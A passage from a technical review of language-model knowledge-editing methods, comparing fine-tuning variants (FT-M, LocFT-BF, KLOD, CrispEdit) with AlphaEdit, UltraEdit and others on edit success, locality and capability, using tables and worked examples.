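| WISE | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.104 |
| GRACE | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 1.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MEND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | – |

Edit success averages 9.3% across the six editors. The paper's text gives this as the average without FT-M, but the scores average 9.3% only when FT-M is included. FT-M averages 40.5%, and the other five editors average about 3%.

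FT-M successfully made far more of the edits than any other method, but it also changed between 80% and nearly 100% of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but made almost none of the edits. None of the six methods would be usable in practice after 1,000 such edits.

The usual scoring can make fine-tuning seem to handle long sequences of edits well even when it fails this badly. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, FT-M scored 0.879 under the usual method but 0.013 under WILD.

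To see what happens to early edits, Yang and colleagues divided 100 questions into five batches of 20 and applied them to Llama 3 with MEMIT, retesting all the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they applied later batches. New batches were also less successful when first applied than the first batch had been. A low final score can therefore reflect both edits that stopped working and edits that never worked. They ran this test only with MEMIT, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributes with fine-tuning.

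### Larger batches

Applying edits in larger batches might leave fewer updates that can damage earlier edits. Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 with the three editors that accept batches. On an 80 GB GPU, they could fit at most 80 edits per batch with FT-M, 16 with MEND and all 1,000 with MEMIT.

No method reached 30% at 1,000 edits with any batch size. MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch and got much worse as the batches became smaller, whereas FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got much worse as the batches became larger. MEND scored zero throughout. According to the paper, MEMIT and FT-M differ because MEMIT works out a change for each edit and then combines the changes, while FT-M minimises the average loss over the batch, which can be low even when some edits fail.

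The result for FT-M seems to conflict with the MEMIT paper, where fine-tuning on 10,000 zsRE edits reached 69.6% on the edited questions, but that paper trained on all the edits in one run. Here, FT-M trained on at most 80 edits per batch and finished each batch before starting the next, so 1,000 edits took at least 13 batches, and later batches could overwrite earlier ones. The test therefore gives little evidence about training on all 1,000 edits together, which the same group later used to repair fine-tuning.

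### What this means for SERAC's scores

Yang and colleagues did not test SERAC, so their study has no WILD score for it. How far SERAC's older scores can be trusted depends on how each study calculated them.

In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly. Partial credit therefore can't have inflated SERAC's edit success of 0.986 on ordinary questions, with or without teacher forcing. That score should therefore hold when the model writes freely up to the length of the correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues don't specify whether the model also had to stop by itself.

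The 2023 scores are less certain. Yang and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues as an example of the usual scoring. If their scores are match ratios and no answer has more than four tokens, each wrong answer loses at least a quarter of its credit. A match ratio of $m$ then means that the share of fully correct answers is at least

$$1 - 4(1 - m)$$

For SERAC's 99.80% with T5-XL on zsRE, this gives at least 99.2%, so teacher forcing can have made almost no difference. For its 90.16% with GPT-J, the true share could be anywhere between about 61% and 90%. Fine-tuning's 54.70% in the same test has no useful lower bound. These limits apply only to answers of the correct length. FT-M's fall from 1.000 to 0.202 shows that even a perfect score can drop sharply when the model chooses where to stop.

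SERAC's design offers some protection against that. FT-M trains the weights that generate the answer for a few steps on a few words. SERAC's in-scope answers come from a separate small model that was trained to write whole answers before any edits were made, and edits don't change it. This model has probably learned where short answers end. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured 96.9% edit success for SERAC by exact match after 1,024 edits. They describe free generation of up to 20 tokens for their own editor, EREN, but don't describe SERAC's generation separately.

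The instruction before the question is a bigger worry, because SERAC's classifier and small model were both trained on questions without one. The small model had already failed on Chen and colleagues' true-or-false rewordings, and an instruction to reason step by step would probably be even harder for a model with 60 million weights. Lin points out in *Prompt-based model editing* that SERAC's performance doesn't improve with a larger base model.

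SERAC's locality is easier to predict because the base model still writes and stops as it did before the edits. SERAC could lose about as many unrelated answers as FT-M did only if its classifier matched nearly every question to an edit. An unfamiliar instruction at the start of each prompt might conceivably cause that.

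## Fine-tuning over the whole set of edits: LocFT-BF, 2025 to 2026

After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, FT-M did better than the other five editors but still averaged only 40.5% edit success. Yang's group then examined how existing editing code trains the model and concluded that the order of training was largely responsible for the low success rate. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, the group's ICLR 2026 paper, calls the usual order depth-first because the code trains on one edit until the model has memorised it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it goes through all the examples in small groups (mini-batches), then reshuffles them and repeats.

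### Five edits in two orders

Suppose an engineer trains a model on five edits, with 25 steps for each. Depth-first training takes all 25 steps on edit 1, then all 25 on edit 2, and so on. By the end, the model has been trained for 100 steps on other edits since the last step on edit 1, and any of those steps may have undone that edit.

Breadth-first training makes 25 passes over all five edits, in a new random order each time, such as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 and then 2, 5, 4, 1, 3. With one edit per step, this also takes 125 steps. When training ends, at most four steps have passed since the model last trained on any given edit. With 1,000 edits, that gap is at most 999 steps, whereas under depth-first training it reaches 24,975 steps for the first edit.

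The two orders also minimise different things. Breadth-first training lowers the average loss over all $k$ edits,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(x_i;\theta)$$

while the last stage of depth-first training lowers only $L(x_k;\theta)$, whatever happens to the rest.

A toy model with two weights shows why returning to old edits helps. Its answer to a question is the dot product of its weights with the question's vector, and the weights start at $(0, 0)$. Edit A has the vector $(1, 0)$ and should give 1. Edit B has $(0.6, 0.8)$ and should give −1. Training on A until it is right moves the weights to $(1, 0)$, and training on B then moves them to $(0.04, -1.28)$. The answer to B is now right, but the answer to A has dropped to 0.04.

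The weights $(1, -2)$ satisfy both edits, so the model could fit both from the start. If training keeps repeating A and then B, the answer to A after each of the next four passes is 0.65, 0.88, 0.96 and 0.98.

### The test at 1,000 edits

To isolate the effect of the order, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits both ways, with one edit per step and all other settings the same. They scored the model's freely written answers. They measured general capability as the average score on five benchmarks covering exam questions, Google searches, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. Before editing, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B scores 57.26.

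| Method on LLaMA-3-8B | Edit success, depth-first | Edit success, breadth-first | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.00% | 0.00% | 14.96 | 23.47 |
| FT-M | 75.30% | 99.70% | 28.30 | 39.30 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.80% | 90.50% | 44.81 | 49.89 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.30% | 1.00% | 57.13 | 57.38 |

(AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA train a compact correction to the weights instead of the full matrices.)

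FT-M improved even more on the other two models, from 41.10% to 100% on Mistral and from 58.70% to 99.80% on Qwen2.5. On LLaMA its generalization rose from 67.20% to 91.80%.

To see which edits depth-first training loses, Yang and colleagues split the 1,000 edits into five groups of 200 and tested FT-M on each.

| Group | Depth-first, after the last edit | Breadth-first, after five passes |
|---|---|---|
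| 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Under depth-first training, the earlier groups started with high scores and then declined as training moved on, as expected if later edits overwrite earlier ones. All five groups improved together under breadth-first training.

FT-L never got above 0.60% on any model or dataset in this test, in either order. Here FT-L means one-layer fine-tuning with an $L_\infty$ limit and a loss that uses a single prediction for the whole answer. Yang and colleagues blame the loss, which can't teach an answer of several words. FT-L's failure is therefore not evidence against projected fine-tuning. Its low capability scores are also odd for a method that limits weight changes, and suggest that the limit was loose or inactive.

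The order of training can't explain all of fine-tuning's recovery. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-M got only 1.3% of answers right after 1,000 depth-first zsRE edits to Llama 3, while in the LocFT-BF study it got 75.30% with the same order. Each training answer now ends with a stop marker, whereas the earlier models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The marker probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the new study also uses the instruction-tuned version of the model.

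### Mini-batches and the choice of layer

Breadth-first training with one edit per step gave FT-M nearly perfect edit success, but capability was still 18 points below the unedited model's. Larger mini-batches recovered much of this loss but slightly reduced generalization. Yang and colleagues argue that the gradient from a single edit is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole set, and that averaging over many edits cancels some of the noise.

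A second possible reason is that larger batches mean fewer steps. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the same breadth-first procedure with 25 passes, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.0005. For 1,000 edits, that takes 250 steps, compared with 25,000 at one edit per step. With Adam, this cuts the largest possible change to any weight from about 12.5 to 0.125. Actual changes are much smaller than either figure because steps partly cancel, but large batches may work partly by limiting weight changes, as Zhu and colleagues did explicitly.

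To choose a layer, the group tested five options in each of LLaMA's 32 layers: the whole layer, all of its attention weights, all of its feed-forward weights, the up-projection matrix alone, or the down-projection matrix alone. They trained each of these 160 locations on 1,000 zsRE edits, and almost all gave nearly perfect edit success. A model can evidently learn a new answer in many places, regardless of where causal tracing suggests it stored the old one.

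Generalization was best when training changed early layers (roughly 3 to 8) or more of the weights. Capability held up best when training changed later layers or only a single matrix. Yang and colleagues prioritized capability, reasoning that extra training data can repair generalization, and chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA. The best location varies by model, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was layer 6.

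The resulting method is called LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. A comparison with breadth-first fine-tuning of all the weights supports localizing the updates on LLaMA. After 3,000 zsRE edits, training all the weights gave a capability score of 40.44, compared with 56.03 for LocFT-BF in the same software. But training all the weights generalized better (87.57% against 79.10%), and on Qwen2.5-7B it caused no loss of capability on zsRE. The paper's conclusion that full fine-tuning is too destructive to be practical is therefore too broad.

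### Why larger batches had hurt before

The QAEdit study found that larger batches made FT-M much worse, but it finished training on each batch before starting the next. Its training was therefore still depth-first, with a group of edits in place of a single one, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the new result.

The amount of training may have been about the same. EasyEdit settings posted by haoyuwangwhy use 25 steps for each request. If the QAEdit study did the same, 1,000 edits in batches of 80 took 13 batches and 325 steps. Breadth-first training with Jeong and colleagues' settings takes 250 steps. Each edit contributes to 25 steps either way, but breadth-first training spreads those steps over the whole run and batches each edit with different edits every time.

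The earlier study attributed failed edits to averaging the loss over a batch. LocFT-BF also minimises an average loss, yet almost none of its edits fail, so averaging alone can't have caused the failures.

### From 3,000 edits to 100,000

The main comparison used 3,000 edits and six other editors. RLEdit trains a second network by reinforcement learning to produce weight updates that work well over a long sequence. UltraEdit calculates its updates directly with linear algebra and needs no such training. These are the results for zsRE on LLaMA-3-8B:

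| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Capability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.26 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.23% | 23.30% | 25.67 | 9.90 |
| WISE | 4.17% | 3.50% | – | 14.42 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50% | 40.57% | 54.71 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.67% | 59.40% | 57.41 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93% | 22.67% | 55.93 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% | 75.83% | 57.04 | 0.27 |

(The sixth, RECT, made almost none of its edits.)

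LocFT-BF had the highest edit success on all three models and all three datasets, beating the next best editor by an average of 33.72 points. Its lead in generalization was less consistent. On CounterFact, where the "rephrased" prompts put irrelevant text before the original question, LocFT-BF scored 33.23% on LLaMA, below MEMIT's 48.47%. MEMIT trains with such prefixes. When Yang and colleagues added five random prefixes per edit to LocFT-BF's training data, its score rose to 50.93%.

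The group's talk slides for *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* report a capability loss of at most 0.33% in all settings. That is true of LLaMA, but Mistral lost 2.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the dataset.

At 100,000 zsRE edits, LocFT-BF still had nearly perfect edit success on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while RLEdit and UltraEdit badly damaged the models beyond 20,000 edits. The largest test made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, and no other fine-tuning result comes close to this scale. Edit success was 99.80%, and the capability score fell from 64.84 to 62.54. Generalization was 57.60%, so the model failed on rephrased versions of about 42,000 edits. Model size seems to be part of the reason, because after only 1,000 edits generalization was already between 65% and 68% on the 72B model, compared with 83.40% on the 7B model.

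### Keeping the list of edits

The paper describes these as sequential edits, but LocFT-BF starts with all the edits and trains on them together. Under the definitions used for the other studies, this is batch editing. Depth-first FT-M, despite its faults, can add a new edit without training on the old ones again.

When new edits arrive, LocFT-BF trains again on the accumulated set, so someone has to keep the list. Suppose 100 edits arrive every day for 30 days and the engineer retrains daily. The training sets have 100, 200 and so on up to 3,000 edits, for a total of

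$$100\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 30) = 46{,}500$$

At 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining takes about three and a half hours over the month, compared with under 14 minutes for training once on all 3,000 edits. The total time grows with the square of the number of days, so an operator with frequent updates would want to retrain less often and accept a delay before new facts are added.

Yang and colleagues reply that real requests rarely arrive one at a time, and that breadth-first training can take in new ones incrementally. They also stress how little time each edit takes. A second implementation, in the training library LlamaFactory, cut that time to 0.04 seconds, which would bring the month's total to about half an hour. This is a good answer for a few thousand edits, but it is less convincing for 100,000 edits on a 72B model, where repeating the whole run for one urgent correction would take a lot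 of compute.

Keeping the list also makes SERAC and other retrieval methods obvious rivals, since they need the same list and can use a new entry immediately. SERAC is not among the baselines, and neither is EREN or LTE. LocFT-BF keeps fine-tuning's advantage of adding nothing to the cost of answering. Whether it gives better answers than a retrieval editor after thousands of edits is a question that this study can't settle. (CrispEdit, the 2026 method that projects updates by direction, does have a comparison with LocFT-BF.)

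### The damage that benchmarks missed

Yang and colleagues replaced locality with general capability, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of damage. General capability is a poor substitute for locality. Jeong and colleagues ran LocFT-BF's official code with 3,000 edits on the same LLaMA model and measured both. They also introduced KLOD, a version of breadth-first fine-tuning with a different loss.

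| Dataset and method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 99.77% | 55.83% | 1.87% | 41.92 |
| CounterFact, KLOD | 99.70% | 47.37% | 44.75% | 60.77 |
| zsRE, LocFT-BF | 99.93% | 89.21% | 51.24% | 62.10 |
| zsRE, KLOD | 99.89% | 86.85% | 86.47% | 61.42 |

(The unedited model's capability in this setup was 62.11. The first three scores use teacher forcing.)

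On zsRE, LocFT-BF left capability unchanged but altered nearly half of the predictions on unrelated questions, which measure locality. On CounterFact it altered almost all of them, and runs with other random seeds gave the same result. The locality questions are short factual prompts much like the edits, whereas benchmark questions usually come with instructions, worked examples or answer options. This probably explains why editing affects the locality questions more. For someone who wants to change 3,000 facts and keep the others, locality is the more relevant measure.

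The rerun's capability results on CounterFact also differ from the original's. Jeong and colleagues measured a 20-point loss, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost none. Both used the same model and layer, and neither paper explains the difference.

KLOD tries to prevent the damage by changing what the model learns from each edit. The usual loss keeps rewarding the model for making the new answer more probable, even when it is already the clear favourite, and doesn't care what happens to the alternatives. KLOD's loss has three parts:

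$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

The first part raises the probability of each token in the new answer to 0.85 and then stops. The second penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, and the third penalises changes in the model's predictions as it processes the question.

If each name is one token, a model might give "Starmer" a probability of 0.80, "Sunak" 0.10 and "Burnham" 0.01. If an edit raises "Burnham" to 0.85, the probabilities of all the other tokens must sum to 0.15. The second part of the loss is zero if they shrink in proportion, to about 0.12 for "Starmer" and 0.015 for "Sunak". Without this part of the loss, locality on CounterFact fell from 44.75% to 9.15%. Stopping at a threshold had almost no effect by itself.

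On LLaMA, the improvement came with a drop of more than eight points in generalization on CounterFact. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 brought generalization to 62.35% but lowered locality to 19.48%, so changing the threshold shifts the trade-off without removing it. With 150,000 zsRE edits, locality was around 60% for KLOD, 30% for LocFT-BF and 10% for UltraEdit.

### Training on facts that should stay the same

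An earlier remedy for poor locality was to include unedited facts in the training data, as Gangadhar and Stratos did in 2024. Their paper, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, also trained on the whole set of edits together, but it did not single out the order of training as the reason others had failed. For each of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, they added 20 unedited facts and 15 pseudo-paraphrases, made by putting random generated words before the prompt. Training on the resulting 360,000 examples took two to two and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

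They added the components one at a time. On CounterFact the scores were:

| Training | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Loss on the new answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Plus paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Plus unedited facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The paraphrases restored generalization, and the unedited facts nearly doubled the neighbourhood score. These scores only measure which of two answers is more probable, so high values are much easier to reach than on Jeong and colleagues' locality measure. Zhu and colleagues' mixture failed in 2020, but it had far fewer unchanged facts per edit and a tight limit on weight changes. Training only layers 3 to 5 raised the neighbourhood score further, to 80.2%.

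The unedited facts came from CounterFact's own training data and have the same form as the test prompts, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions. These short factual sentences evidently protect short factual answers but not the model's longer writing. Fluency fell from 622.4 to 352.0, not far above the 293.9 of the MEMIT paper's fine-tuning baseline. Mixing in ordinary Wikipedia text, with a tenth of the weight in the loss, raised fluency to 609.2 and lowered the combined edit score by less than two points.

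### Why UltraEdit and RLEdit don't collapse sooner

UltraEdit and RLEdit never return to old edits, yet they stay stable for far longer than ROME or depth-first fine-tuning. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, traced this to a step that both methods share, which they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor takes the input to the matrix it will change and the gradient at that matrix's output, and joins them into one vector $z$. It then subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation, both calculated over all the edits so far:

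$$\tilde z_t = \frac{z_t - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\left(\bar z_t - m_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of edits in the current batch, $\bar z_t$ is their average and $N_t$ is the total so far. With batches of 100 edits, the 200th batch moves the mean only 1/200 of the way towards that batch's average.

Subtracting the mean matters because the gradients of different edits tend to share a large component. Suppose two edits have gradients $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$. These point in almost the same direction, so an update for one edit strongly affects the other. If the running mean is $(10, 0, 0)$, subtracting it leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which are at right angles, so the updates don't interfere.

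Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weight updates become nearly perpendicular to one another and stay bounded in size. A hundred perpendicular updates, each of length $c$, move the weights only $10c$, whereas a hundred in the same direction would move them $100c$. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing goes on. This can't be checked directly, but the running estimates settled down in their experiments.

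Removing the normalization made both editors collapse in a test with 20,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. A second experiment tested the later half of the edits with and without the earlier half first. The later edits went better when the earlier ones came first, contrary to what other studies of sequential editing suggest. The earlier edits had given the editor a more accurate mean and standard deviation. Ma and colleagues applied this finding in their own editor, StableEdit, which makes some practice edits before the real ones.

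This addresses overwriting differently from LocFT-BF. The editor needs to keep only its running statistics, not the list of edits, and to process each new batch only once. But an editor can be stable without being very successful. UltraEdit, for example, had 34.93% edit success after 3,000 edits.

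## Fine-tuning projected away from sensitive directions: CrispEdit, 2026

Zhu and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could move the weights, but let it move them in any direction. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) sets no limit on distance, but at each step it removes the part of the update that lies in the directions that would most affect the model's other answers. Identifying these directions is the hard part. AlphaEdit, an earlier editor, has a simpler way of choosing them.

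### Updates that give zero on stored inputs

AlphaEdit changes the same feed-forward matrices as ROME and MEMIT. Such a matrix $W$ turns each input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, look for an update $\Delta$ with $\Delta k = 0$ for every input that belongs to a fact the model should keep. Then

$$(W+\Delta)k = Wk + \Delta k = Wk$$

and the matrix gives the same output as before, however large the update is. The updates that pass this test make up the null space of the stored inputs.

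In a small example, a matrix has a single row of two weights, $(1, 1)$. The stored input is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its output is 1.4. An edit should raise the output for the input $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 3. The shortest update that does so is $(2, 0)$, but it also raises the stored output to 2.6. Updates that leave the stored output unchanged must be multiples of $(0.8, -0.6)$, because $0.8\times0.6 - 0.6\times0.8 = 0$. Multiplying that vector by 2.5 gives the update $(2, -1.5)$. The new weights are $(3, -0.5)$, which give 3 for the edited input and still 1.4 for the stored one.

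The projected update is a little longer than the free one, and much longer when the edited input resembles the stored one. To raise the output for $(0.7, 0.7)$ by 2, the projected update would need to be about seven times as long as the free one. If there were a second stored input in any other direction, the projection would allow no edit to the two weights.

Real matrices have thousands of input dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate what to protect from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and almost no direction is completely unused. They therefore compute the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the stored inputs, and keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. A matrix $P$ projects updates onto those directions. AlphaEdit then solves

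$$\min_\Delta\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the inputs and desired outputs of the new edits, and $K_p$ holds the inputs of earlier edits. The sampled facts get near-strict protection from $P$. Earlier edits get only a penalty, which competes with the new edits.

After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.90% on the edited prompts and 67.88% on the neighbourhood prompts. Direct fine-tuning scored 83.33% and 46.63%, respectively. The unedited model had scored 89.48% on the neighbourhood prompts, so AlphaEdit still lowered that score by 21.60 points. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and only up to the 0.01 cutoff. The main comparison includes no editor with an external memory, and SERAC appears only in an appendix.

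Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks in turn, uses the same kind of null space but projects every fine-tuning step onto it. *LibContinual* (2025), a review and software library for such training, notes that restricting updates to this space limits what the network can still learn.

### Protecting the loss instead of the layer

Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL restrict weight changes more than necessary. If a layer has two outputs and the rest of the network ignores the second, changing the weights that produce the second output does no harm. A null-space method still forbids the change if it alters that output for a stored input. They prove that, within one layer, every update in the null space of the inputs also leaves the loss flat, but the reverse need not hold. Protecting the loss therefore allows updates in at least as many directions.

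CrispEdit returns to the problem that Zhu and colleagues had replaced with a distance limit. It approximates the change in the loss on general text by the same kind of quadratic formula as in their appendix,

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the weight change and $G$ is a matrix of curvatures. If $G$ assigns a curvature of 100 to one weight and 1 to another, moving both by 0.1 costs $\tfrac12(100\times0.01 + 1\times0.01) = 0.505$. Removing the movement of the first weight cuts the cost to 0.005.

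The earlier version assumed that the model was at a minimum of its loss, which is rarely true of large models. Ikram and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order effect of a change in the model's outputs. The matrix $G$ is then the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the average of $J^\top H J$ over the sampled text. $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change.

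### K-FAC and the threshold

Computing $G$ exactly is out of the question. One down-projection matrix in LLaMA-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have some 3.4 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed to speed up training. For each layer it replaces the large matrix with a Kronecker product of two small ones:

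$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The vector $a$ is the layer's input, and $g$ is the gradient at its output. For the same LLaMA matrix, $A$ and $S$ together have about 222 million entries. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) presents this reduction in size as the purpose of the method.

The curvature of a direction is now the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $S$. Suppose $A$ has the eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and $S$ has 5 and 0.01. The four products are 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. CrispEdit removes directions, starting with the most sensitive, until they account for at least a share $\gamma$ of the total curvature. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it removes only the direction with curvature 50, which makes up 98.8% of the total. A method based only on inputs would also remove the direction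 with curvature 0.1, because that direction uses the common input, whose eigenvalue in $A$ is 10.

The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Run the unedited model on Wikipedia samples (10,000 in the main tests), compute $A$ and $S$ for the down-projection matrices of five layers, and store their eigenvectors.
2. Fine-tune those matrices on mini-batches of edits, with the loss covering only the new answers, as in FT-M.
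3. At each step, rotate the gradient into the stored eigenvectors, set the high-curvature entries to zero, rotate it back and update the weights.

The final update may still move the weights slightly in sensitive directions. The published algorithm projects the gradient before the update, and its settings list Adam as the optimiser. Adam scales each weight's step separately. In the two-weight example, its first step on the gradient $(2, -1.5)$ would move both weights by the same amount, in the direction $(1, -1)$, which changes the stored output.

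Ikram and colleagues checked the approximation on a network small enough to compute the exact curvature. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while projecting updates away from directions that mattered for digits. Using the exact curvature gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. K-FAC came reasonably close, and Adam-NSCL's input-based projection did worse.

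### Three thousand edits on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

The main test used 3,000 zsRE edits and scored them with WILD, the free-writing evaluation from the QAEdit study. In the table, the prompts for the first two scores include the usual instruction before the question, and those for the third contain only the question. General capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Success, question alone | General capability | Time |
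|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 64.2 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 4 min 32 s |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 46.2 | 29 min 19 s |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 48.1% | 46.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 59.7% | 25.2% | 64.1 | 22 min 15 s |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 57.4% | 63.8 | 4 min 6 s |

(Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a difference of a point or so means little. CrispEdit's time probably leaves out the curvature calculation, which it needs only once per model.)

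The direct fine-tuning row is effectively CrispEdit without its projection, so the projection accounts for a gain of 34 points in edit success and nearly 13 in capability. But both versions scored 99.1% on the edited questions under teacher forcing, so the projection did not help the model learn more facts. Asked about the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, the directly fine-tuned model wrote "endangered species" over and over, while CrispEdit's model wrote it once and stopped. WILD's judge marks such repetition as wrong.

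LocFT-BF also scored 99.1% under teacher forcing. In Yang and colleagues' own test with 3,000 zsRE edits, it got 98.97% of freely written answers right. Their training answers ended with a stop marker, and if the rerun left that out, the 69.5% here understates the method's accuracy. At least some of CrispEdit's lead therefore comes from ending answers cleanly.

CrispEdit's lead also depends on $\gamma$. Ikram and colleagues tried seven values on 3,000 zsRE edits and used the best, 0.7, for the zsRE result, but they ran the baselines with the settings chosen by the baselines' developers. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used for the other two datasets, CrispEdit scored 71.2% on zsRE, about the same as AlphaEdit and LocFT-BF.

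On CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit again had the highest edit success when the prompt included the instruction. When the prompt contained only the question, AlphaEdit had higher edit success than CrispEdit (50.5% against 38.4% on CounterFact, and 73.9% against 28.4% on WikiBigEdit), but the model edited with AlphaEdit had lower general capability in both cases.

The benchmarks also miss damage to nearby facts, as they did for LocFT-BF. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited model scored 89.4%, AlphaEdit 69.1%, CrispEdit 55.2%, direct fine-tuning 47.9% and LocFT-BF 44.6%. CrispEdit protects what matters for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, but a sample of that text contains little about, for example, which other organisations are in Ankara. AlphaEdit looks better at this scale for someone who mainly wants to preserve neighbouring facts.

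Ikram and colleagues did not test SERAC or any other editor with an external memory. They also had no baseline that limits how far the weights move, as Zhu and colleagues' method does, so their results can't show whether limiting the direction of movement works better.

### How much to project away

The tests with different values of $\gamma$ show what happens when an editor protects too little or too much.

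| $\gamma$ | Edit success, zsRE | Edit success, CounterFact | School mathematics after the CounterFact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.2% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| 0.99 | 37.8% | 51.6% | 76.5% |

The unedited model scored 73.5% in mathematics. On CounterFact, weak projection damaged the model so much that it made the edits worse too. At 0.99, the model kept its abilities but had too few directions left in which to learn the edits.

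The number of Wikipedia samples mattered less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ on zsRE, edit success was 53.6% with ten samples, 74.2% with 100 and 69.9% with 100,000. A hundred samples are evidently enough to find most of the sensitive directions, so the method takes little compute to set up.

### Ten thousand edits, and edits in sequence

Ikram and colleagues also made 10,000 zsRE edits to the same model:

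| Method | Success, 3,000 edits | Success, 10,000 edits | General capability, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 77.4% | 62.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 0.3% | 23.9 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 1.2% | 34.8 |

With the question alone, CrispEdit's success fell much further, from 57.4% to 31.1%. The paper attributes LocFT-BF's decline to the limited capacity of a single layer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' nearly perfect edit success after 100,000 edits to one layer of a similar model.

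Basic CrispEdit needs all the edits at the start, as LocFT-BF does. A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, takes them in groups of 100. After each group it computes $A$ and $S$ for the new edits and adds them to a running average, so later updates also avoid directions that matter to earlier edits. It doesn't have to store the edits. On 3,000 zsRE edits it reached 71.1% with the instruction and 72.8% without, in 44 minutes. Sequential fine-tuning without projection reached 3.6%. Depth-first training can therefore work if something protects the earlier edits, although Yang and colleagues had blamed it for most of fine-tuning's failures.

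The advantage is less clear on a smaller model. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, CrispEdit scored higher than LocFT-BF on zsRE (77.8% against 71.4%) but lower on WikiBigEdit (62.9% against 76.8%). The model's average capability score also fell from 54.2 to 47.5 after the zsRE edits, so the claim in the paper's abstract of an average loss below 1% does not hold here.

### Whether strict projection runs out of room

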